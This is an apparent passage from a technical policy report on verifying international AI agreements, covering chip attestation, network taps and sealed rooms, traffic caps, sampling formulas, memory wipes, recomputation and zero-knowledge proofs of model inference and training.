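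The pilot also ended with the test, so no customer-facing server later attested to running the same weights. That half of the procedure would detect a swapped model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification meeting by the research group FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic has committed to a prototype that ties each output to a particular set of weights.

### Regulators and companies

The method is closest to ready for a government checking companies on its own territory. The two sides can trust the same chip makers, and the government can demand documents, question staff and prosecute executives who lie. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. To extract keys from its chips, a company would need several employees to commit a serious crime and keep quiet about it. Many AI developers also rent their chips, so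 access to the machines is controlled by a cloud company that faces its own legal risks.

The main obstacle is model size. According to FAR.AI, current versions of confidential computing are generally not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, a server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so such a model has to be spread over several servers with encrypted links between them. But in 2025 Gu and colleagues could use only one of the eight H100s in their machine in confidential mode, and a year later Asad and Grunseid ran all eight of their B200s that way. For domestic rules, a regulator could reasonably plan to use attestation for medium-sized models now and for the largest ones within about two years, if demand for private AI services keeps cloud companies investing.

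### Rival states

The assumption that the operator and the manufacturer won't collude is much harder to defend between the United States and China. When China checks an American data center, the chips, the certificates and the list of approved hashes all come from American companies, which Washington might be able to compel. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not secretly certified a fake key. Washington would likewise have to trust Chinese keys when checking chips made by Huawei or another Chinese company.

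Inspecting a chip doesn't settle whether it can be trusted. Nvidia has published few details about several of its security components, so Gu and colleagues had to work out their functions by intercepting traffic and reading patents. They also scanned an H100's control registers from outside the enclave, found 1,042 that still returned values in confidential mode, and asked Nvidia what they are for. The registers may well be harmless, but a foreign intelligence service would not assume that. Examining a finished chip thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden function destroys it, which is one reason some researchers want new chips that both sides can trust from the start.

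An American verifier checking Nvidia chips in China can trust the manufacturer, but China has physical control of the chips. Published physical attacks have defeated attestation on server chips, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from what their products are meant to withstand. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. MIRI doubts that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states for model tests or location checks, which seems right and, if anything, a little mild.

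### What might make an imperfect feature useful

Supporters reasonably reply that nobody needs to rely on the chip alone. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. This is reassuring when the guard is a neutral cloud company. Under a treaty, though, the guards would work for the prover, so this protection works only if the verifier's own people or cameras are there too.

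Inspectors can also look for tampering by examining a random sample of chips. If a state has tampered with 1,000 of the 50,000 chips at a site, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the state has tampered with only 100, the chance falls to about 26%, but 100 chips can't do much forbidden training. This assumes that tampering leaves marks an inspector can recognize, which nobody has shown for today's chips. The verifier also has to tie each key to a particular chip in a particular rack, or the prover could use one stolen key to vouch for many machines.

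Another option, suggested by Schnabl and colleagues, is to run the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. If an American and a Chinese chip both gave the same result, a forger would have to defeat both. This increases the risk of a leak, because the weights and test questions would be inside every enclave, and a flaw in any one could expose them all.

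*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines several of these pieces. Chips use confidential computing to produce commitments, which are short strings that fix the code and data without revealing them. The prover later reveals the real code and data inside a neutral data center that both states have built and secured, where agreed programs check them against the rules. Both sides also inspect the hardware in all the relevant data centers and monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues think a rapid rollout is possible because many leading chips already have the feature. But the neutral data center, inspection routines and monitoring do not exist, and they rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort.

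Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious about the chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They treat on-chip security as one of six layers of verification, along with external monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect states to be able to get around the on-chip layer until research makes substantial progress, and they say some insecure chips might have to be replaced.

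For an agreement in 2028, attestation could therefore make cheating harder and show inspectors where to look, but neither state should accept a signed statement alone as proof. A state that wanted to misreport thousands of chips would have to tamper with many machines while inspectors were visiting and interviewing employees, and it could not be sure of going unnoticed. Much of that protection comes from having inspectors on site, where they can also install their own equipment, which would not depend on Nvidia's keys.

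## Monitors added to existing data centers

The simplest thing inspectors could do inside a data center is disconnect some of its cables. A large AI data center consists of cabinets called racks, which might each hold the equivalent of 100 H100s. Very fast cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Training depends on those cables much more than inference does, so an agreement that allowed inference but not training could cap the data that enters and leaves each rack. Inspectors could enforce the cap without trusting the chips inside.

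### Why a traffic cap slows training most

When developers train a model on many racks, each rack processes a different share of the training data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for each of the model's weights. The racks then pool their gradients, update the model and start on the next share, usually within seconds. During inference, a rack can answer customers' requests without the other racks, and most of the data passing through its cables is text.

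A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a gradient of a trillion bytes. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, puts the capacity of the cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, so they can carry that gradient in 2.5 seconds. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, the same transfer would take about 28 hours. Clymer thinks a strong model needs at least thousands of these exchanges, and at that rate the first thousand would take more than three years.

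The same cap would barely affect a chatbot. By Clymer's figures, Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If all those chips did inference, a rack of 100 handled about 6,000 tokens a second, which is 20 to 25 kilobytes of text. Clymer therefore considers a cap as low as 100 kilobytes a second, under which one gradient would take almost four months to send. Companies would first have to send answers more compactly. Many services stream each token separately, which adds about 200 bytes of formatting per token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Either cap would also hinder video and AI agents that watch a screen while they work.

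The 28-hour figure applies if each rack sends its whole gradient at every step. Researchers have developed training methods that send much less, but there is little public evidence on how well these methods would work across thousands of racks. Clymer concluded in April 2026 that a cap would hardly slow training, even if the verifier also checked the traffic as accurately as existing prototypes can. Better algorithms could make any fixed cap even less effective, especially if AI systems help invent them. A cap is still worth having as a first layer, because it is cheap and leaves less traffic to examine.

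Monitoring also doesn't need to be perfect, because hidden chips limit what it can achieve. Suppose 1.5% of a state's chips are hidden, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and monitoring makes training on the rest 100 times slower. The monitored chips could then do about as much forbidden training as 1% of the state's chips could without monitoring, which is less than the hidden chips could do. Slowing them 1,000 times would gain little more. Clymer assumes that 5% might be hidden, since intelligence agencies' past counts of covert weapons had a median error of about 15%. A 20-fold slowdown would then leave the monitored chips able to do roughly as much forbidden training as the hidden ones. The comparison is rough and a little generous to the verifier, because it treats the hidden and monitored chips as separate projects.

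### One request, from the tap to the verdict

A verifier has to record the remaining traffic to learn what it contains, but that traffic includes customers' requests and sometimes the model itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya for MIRI, describes how two hostile states might record it without exposing the contents. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government colluding with its companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is a government that wants to use the monitoring equipment to steal secrets.

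Inspectors first divide the chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred each, and make sure every cable leading in or out of a group passes through a network tap. Taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, and about 100 American service providers have probes installed for lawful wiretaps. The verifier's guards and cameras watch the building and the cabling so that no one can run a cable around a tap.

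Suppose a customer asks a model to summarize a contract. The contract travels through the tapped cable to the chips, and the summary comes back the same way. The tap copies the traffic without interpreting it, computes a hash of each batch of data, and sends only the signed hashes to the verifier. The hashes don't reveal the contract, but if the prover later changes its account of the data, the account won't match them. The prover stores the original data, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of which hashes belong to which requests.

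Later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover delivers the data to a sealed room inside its own data center, where computers with no uncontrolled link to the outside examine it. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The computers hash the contract and the summary again and compare the results with the recorded hashes. Then they run the model the prover says it used on the contract and check whether it produces the same summary. They also check whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the work was training or served a forbidden purpose.

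If everything is in order, the verifier learns little more than that the hashes it asked about passed. If something is wrong, the room can release the hashes of the suspicious records for investigation. A prover that can't produce data to match a hash fails the check. A rerun that gives a different summary may have an innocent explanation, so the two sides have to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

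The verifier can also recheck old records with new software. A cheater would have to fool both today's checks and any the verifier invents while the records exist, which could be for years. This requires the prover to store a great deal of data or be able to regenerate it exactly. Even when a check finds nothing wrong, the verifier has to trust that the room ran it properly.

A tap placed close to the chips records more of what they do, but it is harder to build. Baker and colleagues consider tapping the connections between individual chips very difficult because these carry terabytes every second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between chips or racks misses any traffic that stays below that level of the network. The *System Overview*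 accepts this gap, arguing that the results of any hidden work would have to leave through a tapped cable to be useful.

Training is harder to monitor because its traffic runs between racks. The monitored group might have to include a whole training cluster, or else the taps would have to sample extremely fast links. In the discussion of the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. An early agreement could then verify that certain chips were doing only approved inference, but would have weaker evidence about any training it allowed.

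### Equipment that neither side has to trust

The verifier's own engineers would have to build the tap, so the prover would again fear spying. A chip that both governments trust could address this, but Cankaya thinks researchers should stop prioritizing such chips. The draft instead gives each side its own devices and uses simple optical parts to show both sides the same signals.

The most important part is a fiber splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no electronics or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The verifier's tap sends its hashes through a splitter, so the prover receives exactly the same stream as the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and will notice if the tap sends anything other than the correct hashes.

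A hostile tap might still leak information through the timing of its signals or slight changes to the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh light, in batches or at random intervals. The prover could then alter the hashes on the way, so a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

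In the sealed room, the same idea requires at least three sets of computers from different suppliers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. The prover would have to corrupt both the verifier's machine and the third party's to get a false all-clear, and the verifier would have to corrupt the prover's machine to smuggle out a secret in the results.

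Simple, well-guarded computers are too slow to run a large model, but each side can use an ordinary AI chip for the heavy calculation without trusting it. A small trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer that the prover reported, and then compares the two answers. A sabotaged chip can't copy the reported answer, so it has to do the calculation.

The room still needs much stricter shielding than the rest of the data center. A leak of 1 kilobit a second would take about 250 years to release a trillion-byte model, but only eight seconds to release a 1,000-character description of a valuable research idea. A deliberate malfunction can also carry one bit of information, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. The room may need only three racks, which makes extreme precautions affordable. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent,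 since engineers in that field designed systems that analyze radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room, and Cankaya called the draft outdated in a later note because these proofs now look more practical than it assumed.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the tap in more detail, for data centers with 100,000 or more chips. Their device also overwrites spare fields in network traffic, where someone could hide a message, with random numbers that both sides generate together. They expect one demonstration device on a test bench to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. A version that could withstand attack by an intelligence service would take longer to build, and they leave the physical security of the building to others.

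### How many checks are enough

To rerun every request, the verifier would need about as much computing power as the prover used to serve them. A random sample is much cheaper. Let f be the share of records that are false, for example because an unapproved model produced the answers. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

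1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% are false, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks for the same confidence. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so large data centers are no harder to sample than small ones. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Thirty thousand checks would cover fewer than one request in 500,000. At this scale, a state that falsifies 0.01% of its records could hide 1.7 million requests a day. A verifier that makes 3,000 checks a day has a 26% chance of catching that state on the first day and a more than 99.9% chance within a month.

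The formula works only if the prover can't predict which records the verifier will pick, and if the verifier detects every false record it checks. If it detects only half of them, it needs twice as many checks. The formula doesn't cover chips outside the monitored group, or work whose results left by some other route.

Cankaya argues that sampling suits a treaty because a state that cheats usually wants to stay in the agreement. Unlike an ordinary hacker, who can fail and try again, a government may be exposed by a single failed attempt. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. That loss depends on how the other government would respond. If everyone expects it to overlook violations, even an excellent monitoring system will deter very little.

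### When an alarm goes off by mistake

A mismatch might be a sign of cheating, but a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software could also cause it. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a treaty violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it gets used to dismissing them, it can mistake real cheating for another false alarm.

For small violations, the rate of false alarms matters at least as much as the number of checks. Suppose the verifier makes 30,000 checks a day, and one honest record in 10,000 fails for a technical reason. That produces three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. A state that falsified 0.01% of its records would add about three real alarms a day, and investigators would have no quick way to tell them from the false ones. If only one honest record in 10 million failed, there would be about one false alarm a year, and the same cheating would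 be obvious within days.

Critics of Cankaya's draft think false alarms undermine its case for deterrence. The draft would let AI agents judge whether a request served a forbidden purpose, and such judgments will often be wrong. Cankaya replies that the parties should test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common and what causes them. They should also agree on a procedure that reveals more data step by step until investigators can attribute a problem to error or malice. This is sensible, but the draft leaves negotiators to design the procedure. Arms control treaties need similar procedures, and states have found them difficult when the evidence was ambiguous and the stakes were high.

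Checking whether an answer came from a model on an approved list requires no judgment if recomputing the answer gives exactly the same result, but deciding whether a customer was preparing a fraud does. A first agreement would be much easier to enforce if it relied on exact checks and left rules about purpose to each state's own police and courts.

### Getting the same answer twice

Exact recomputation is hard because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. AI chips run many calculations at once, and the order depends partly on how many requests the chip is processing together. Occasionally these small differences change a token in the answer, and every later token may then change too. A verifier that reran the request would then report a mismatch even though nobody had cheated.

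Cankaya's solution is to record the conditions of each calculation, including the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, and the prover can log it as a single number. Software in the sealed room can then reproduce the original rounding, even on a different kind of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the software is not yet efficient.

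Developers can also write their software so that it always calculates in the same order. In production training, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from this, and the American company Thinking Machines reports about 5%. The companies have their own reason to accept the slowdown, because reproducible calculations make some kinds of training more stable. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection to recomputation, at least for companies that already work this way.

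The stronger objection is that engineers would have to test reproducibility again after every software update for as long as the agreement lasted. Much of the software on AI chips is proprietary, and any update can change the order of calculations without warning. Training is also harder to sample than inference. To rerun one training step, the verifier needs the complete state of the model just before that step, which can take up 10 terabytes or more, while a long inference request takes up a few megabytes.

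A less demanding alternative is a statistical check, which tests whether the declared model could plausibly have given an answer and tolerates small differences. Amodo uses one such check, DiFR, in its pilot. The tolerance reduces false alarms but leaves some output unexplained. Clymer put the unexplained share in existing prototypes at about 1%, and thought it would have to be around a hundred times smaller before anyone could rely on recomputation alone to slow training.

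### Wiping the memory

If some output stays unexplained, the verifier can also try to erase anything that has built up on the chips, including unapproved work in progress, with a memory wipe. The prover overwrites a rack's memory with data the verifier chose, proves that it did so, and then reloads an approved model.

In the proof, the verifier sends a short random number, which the prover's machines use to calculate enough data to fill all of the memory. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and allows very little time to answer. A machine that stored the data can look the values up, but one that kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing ones. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond. Because the server processor in its tests could calculate about 41,000 hashes in that time, Amodo arranged the data so that recalculating any missing value took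 at least 65,536 hashes.

Amodo published its first results in *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey. In a full demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, the procedure wiped an attached disk and more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Amodo also timed parts of the procedure on Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results to estimate that wiping one server tray of the newer GB200 would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks.

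Disks are the bottleneck. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive that the manufacturer rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but after a fast start the average speed fell to about 160, and the job took roughly an hour and a half. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disks in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. This estimate extrapolates from a single drive, and writing to several drives at once might shorten the time considerably.

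Estimates also differ on how much memory a wipe would miss. Amodo expects to get the total below one gigabyte by stripping down the operating system. An outside estimate based on Amodo's own figures is over 100 terabytes for a full rack, because disks contain spare capacity that the computer can't normally reach. The two estimates seem to count different things, and resolving the difference would take a test on a full rack. Moving the disks out of the racks would avoid both the long wipe and the leftover storage, and Amodo wants to study data centers built that way.

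Clymer wanted wipes every few minutes, but each wipe takes 43 minutes, so a machine wiped that often would have no time for other work. A daily wipe would use about 3% of a machine's working time, which an operator could accept, and it would still help by limiting how long forbidden work can accumulate. For now, though, wipes can only supplement a traffic cap and recomputation.

### From pilots to a working system

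Of the retrofits announced so far, Amodo's H200 pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, is the closest to complete. In the second half of 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* listed Amodo's other workstreams as packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Amodo gave no accuracy figures or completion dates for any of them. Its engineers are testing whether passive splitters work reliably on the fastest links, which will affect whether taps can cover training as well as inference.

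Lucid Computing's testbed of H100 servers may be more informative, because the government-funded team that attacks it controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This independence matters because a state could build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practice on it in private, and attack the real system only once an attack worked reliably. Lucid has not yet reported results, so there is no public evidence on how any retrofit performs against a determined opponent.

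Clymer's article includes a judgment of what governments could secure with one year of lead time:

| Method | Secure within one year? |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting the fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Capping each rack's traffic | Yes, down to about 100 kilobytes a second |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably, though perhaps not accurately enough |
| Checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' computing power or memory | Probably, but with many snags and no robust demonstration |
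| Wiping memory | Perhaps impractical |

Clymer thought the methods in the last three rows could substantially slow training if they worked well enough, but in April no known prototype did. In a later note, after further thought and discussion, Clymer considered it feasible to develop these measures at short notice and expected some prototypes within months, with recomputation and memory accounting the most workable. Amodo's pilot fits that forecast, although a prototype may still fall short of the accuracy Clymer asked for.

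The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* assumes that a similar set of retrofits would take one to two years. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort for rules on data-center computing. The estimates differ partly because Clymer asks when particular measures could slow training, while Harack and colleagues include neutral facilities and inspection routines that would convince two rival governments. None of the three estimates is based on experience with a large installation, so a well-funded program might need one to two years, with some risk of overrunning.

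Installation alone could take much of that time. The roughly 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would fill about 130,000 racks at 100 per rack. If each rack needed its own tap, and one team could fit and check one rack a day, 500 teams would need 260 days. Cankaya's larger groups would require fewer taps, and some racks will have been retired by the time an agreement is signed, but many newer ones will have been added. Governments could save months by agreeing on standard fittings and training installers beforehand.

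Disconnecting cables and capping traffic could come first, within a year, while engineers finish the taps and sealed rooms. Clymer thinks even one year of delay could be enough, because governments would have had about two years to develop verification by then and might be ready to build sturdier security into the chips. But if an agreement begins when AI is already inventing better training methods, the caps could lose their effect before the stronger measures are in place.

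## Mathematical proofs of training and inference

The sealed room is the most awkward part of a retrofit, because both governments have to trust the computers in it with secret data. A zero-knowledge proof could make the room unnecessary. The prover would do all the secret work on its own machines and send the verifier a file to check on an ordinary computer at home. Until recently, producing such a proof took far too long for large models. In 2026 the computing needed to prove inference fell so much that spot checks now look practical, but proofs of training are still years away.

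### How to prove one answer

Suppose a company claims that an approved model wrote a particular reply to a particular prompt. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fixes all of them. The hash in an attestation does this too, but a commitment also lets the company show later, without revealing the weights, that a calculation used them. If the company proves its answers in the safety tests against the same commitment, everyone can see that the tested model and the one in service are identical.

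Next, the company writes the model's whole calculation as a list of equations between whole numbers. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, so most of the equations are multiplications and additions. Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, don't reduce to simple arithmetic. For those, the system keeps a fixed table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every input-output pair from these steps appears in the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

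The verifier can't go through all the equations, since that would take at least as long as running the model and would reveal the weights. It relies on random tests, and an old one called Freivalds' algorithm shows the idea. The prover claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C. Once the prover has fixed C, the verifier picks a list of random numbers, r, and checks whether:

A(Br) = Cr

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and r be (3, 10). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and A(Br) and Cr both equal (277, 629). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (277, 639) and the test would fail. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, multiplying A by B takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes 300 million. The arithmetic uses a fixed set of p possible numbers, with p in the billions or larger, and a false C passes with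 probability at most 1 in p.

Real systems use a related test, sumcheck, to reduce the claims about all the matrices to a few claims about committed numbers. The company mixes random numbers into what it discloses so that those last steps don't reveal anything about the weights. The random choices in the tests come from hashing the company's earlier messages, so the company can't pick convenient ones, and anyone can check the finished file later.

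The verifier learns that the committed model produced the reply, but doesn't see the weights or the intermediate results. The prompt and reply can stay hidden too, with the verifier seeing only their hashes from a network tap. Other details, such as the model's number of layers, leak unless the designers take extra care to hide them.

Neither side needs the other's hardware for the check. A faulty or sabotaged chip on the prover's side produces a file that fails the check, and the verifier can run the checking program on any computer. The chips also contain no key that a state could steal to forge statements. The verifier still has to trust the underlying cryptography, the checking program, and the equations that describe the model.

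### What proofs cost in 2026

zkLLM, one of the first systems to handle large language models, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a whole generated reply at once, but the models Xia and colleagues list for it have at most 270 million parameters.

Progress then sped up. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and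 a single processor thread checks it in about 21 seconds.

Later that month Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. Each time in this table is for a single graphics chip:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Not reported |
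| FlashProve | One 1,024-token request | 400 billion (17 billion active) | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 72–94 times |
| Sable | One 4,096-token sequence | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes | About 1,000 times |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured FlashProve against software that reads text in bulk, which is faster per token than writing it. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

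Much faster methods provide weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and proposed an alternative that commits to the entire calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. But the alternative assumes different models produce clearly different internal values, and it reveals some of the weights to the verifier. Rival governments would probably reject it for both reasons.

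Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass, which calculates how to correct each weight, and the correction itself. Published systems mostly prove a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on, and about 8 milliseconds for a laptop to check the result. VeriLoRA is slower. Xia and colleagues note that a single step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

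*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished model performs on inputs that the auditor picks, rather than proving individual training steps, so the computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The reported times, up to 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, are sums of separate benchmarks of individual operations on synthetic data. Verifying a treaty that limits training would also require evidence of how the company made the model, which this kind of proof doesn't provide.

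### A plan for proving whole training runs

Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run makes it about 500,000 times slower. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they expect to add only 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of the saving comes from proving only a random sample of the run.

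The trainer first commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, its chips hash six intermediate matrices in every layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its matrices. The trainer reruns that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries match the earlier hashes and follow from their inputs. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries of a matrix, a trainer who falsified 1% of its entries has almost no chance of escaping detection.

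Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would add 1.6–8.2% to the cost, and hashing would add another 0.5–1.5%. A mix of about 10,000 small challenges and ten full steps would cost roughly $326,000, or about 0.3% of the budget. Even with sampling, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics chips.

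Of these figures, only the overhead of repeatability was measured in a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and found that repeatability slowed training by 1.6% on short sequences and 8.2% on longer ones. They calculated the overhead of the proofs from an assumed number of equations and an assumed proving speed, without producing any proofs. Nobody had proved the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. The researchers call this their riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

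The design also leaves out models such as Maverick that use only part of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning after the main training run, and runs spread over several data centers, all of which developers increasingly rely on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept. Counting from June 2026, that would be mid-2029, and a version that two hostile governments would accept would take longer.

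### One token in a billion

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computing to be practical. In July 2026 a self-described non-expert disagreed, arguing that the verifier doesn't need a proof for every token. In small experiments, proving one token took over a million times as long as producing it. If a data center set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. The verifier would use taps to record what went in and out of each rack, and would choose the tokens at random after the prover had committed to its output.

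By the same sampling formula that applies to recomputation, a prover who falsified a billion tokens would have about a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsified three billion would have a 95% chance. Since a token carries only a few bytes, the author estimated that a cheater could smuggle out a few gigabytes before it should expect to be caught, far too little for a large training run. At the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google reported in May 2025, a company would have to produce about 480,000 proofs a month.

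An early reply accepted the point about sampling but raised an objection from specialists in zero-knowledge proofs. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the proof might have to cover the whole context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the slowdown would rise from a million times to ten billion times. The same 0.1% would then prove one token in ten trillion, and the number of tokens Google could prove would fall to about 48 a month.

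The author answered that each new token could count as a separate small program. While a model generates text, it keeps a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each token. The small program takes this cache and the latest token, and returns the next token and a few new cache entries. If the prover publishes hashes of the cache as it goes, it can prove one step without proving all the earlier ones. The earlier steps could also have been randomly selected for proof, so a cheater who tampered with the cache would run the same risk of being caught there.

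Answering the objection exposed an error in the original estimate. A prover that falsifies a step can hide data in the new cache entries as well as in the token. For Kimi K3, a large model, those entries take up roughly 30 kilobytes per token, about 10,000 times the size of the token. The amount of data that could leak undetected therefore rises from gigabytes to tens of terabytes, which the author still thought tolerable.

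That seems right, though it depends on how training methods develop. Thirty terabytes is enough for about 30 uncompressed gradients of a trillion-parameter model, while Clymer thinks a strong model needs at least thousands of gradient exchanges. Compressing the gradients would allow more exchanges. A cheater could also use the 30 terabytes for something else, such as copying the model to a hidden site.

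FlashProve suggests that the million-fold figure is already out of date, at least for short contexts. If a site with 100,000 H100s used 100 of them for proofs, it could check around 940,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day on a model like Maverick. But FlashProve proves the computation over the whole context window to check one token, so the objection about long contexts still applies. If someone built a prover with a hundredfold slowdown for single steps, the same 0.1% of chips would cover one token in 100,000, and the undetected output would shrink to about 3 gigabytes.

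### What a valid proof can miss

The rounding that complicates recomputation also interferes with the random tests. The two sides of Freivalds' equation add the numbers in different orders, so rounding can make an honestly computed result fail. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a copy that uses whole numbers. On ordinary text, the copy's most likely next token differs from the original's at 7–9% of positions for FlashProve and about 14% for one of the models Solberg tested. The loss of quality can still be small, as Solberg's copies of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test.

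A company that serves the whole-number copy to its customers can prove every answer exactly. If it keeps serving the original, honest answers will sometimes fail the check, far more often than a treaty with 30,000 checks a day could tolerate. Allowing some mismatches leaves room for cheating. According to an estimate in the July argument, a prover could hide about 0.3 bits in each token by choosing among the answers that pass, which is perhaps a tenth of the information in ordinary text.

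*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the original model running and proves random blocks of its real calculation, allowing for differences the size of rounding errors. This avoids the mismatch, but with the default settings a company could falsify just under half of the computation or half of the tokens and still pass. Song was concerned with commercial fraud, such as secretly answering with a cheaper model, which tends to change most of the computation. A treaty would need a much lower limit, and reducing it from half to a tenth makes the proofs take 6.6 times as much computation. Song's full proofs so far cover small models.

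The equations may contain bugs. If the designers leave out an equation, a prover may find a false calculation that satisfies all the others, and the resulting proof will pass every check. Earlier proof systems have had such flaws, and Solberg's paper shows how easily they can arise. To save time, Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about two billion, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. On a 12-hour clock, 5 × 5 equals 1, so an equation can hold on the clock but be false in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg therefore had to prove that no number in the calculation grows large enough to wrap around. The table lookups needed similar care, because a proof for 16,384 tokens contains hundreds of billions of them, enough for their count to wrap around.

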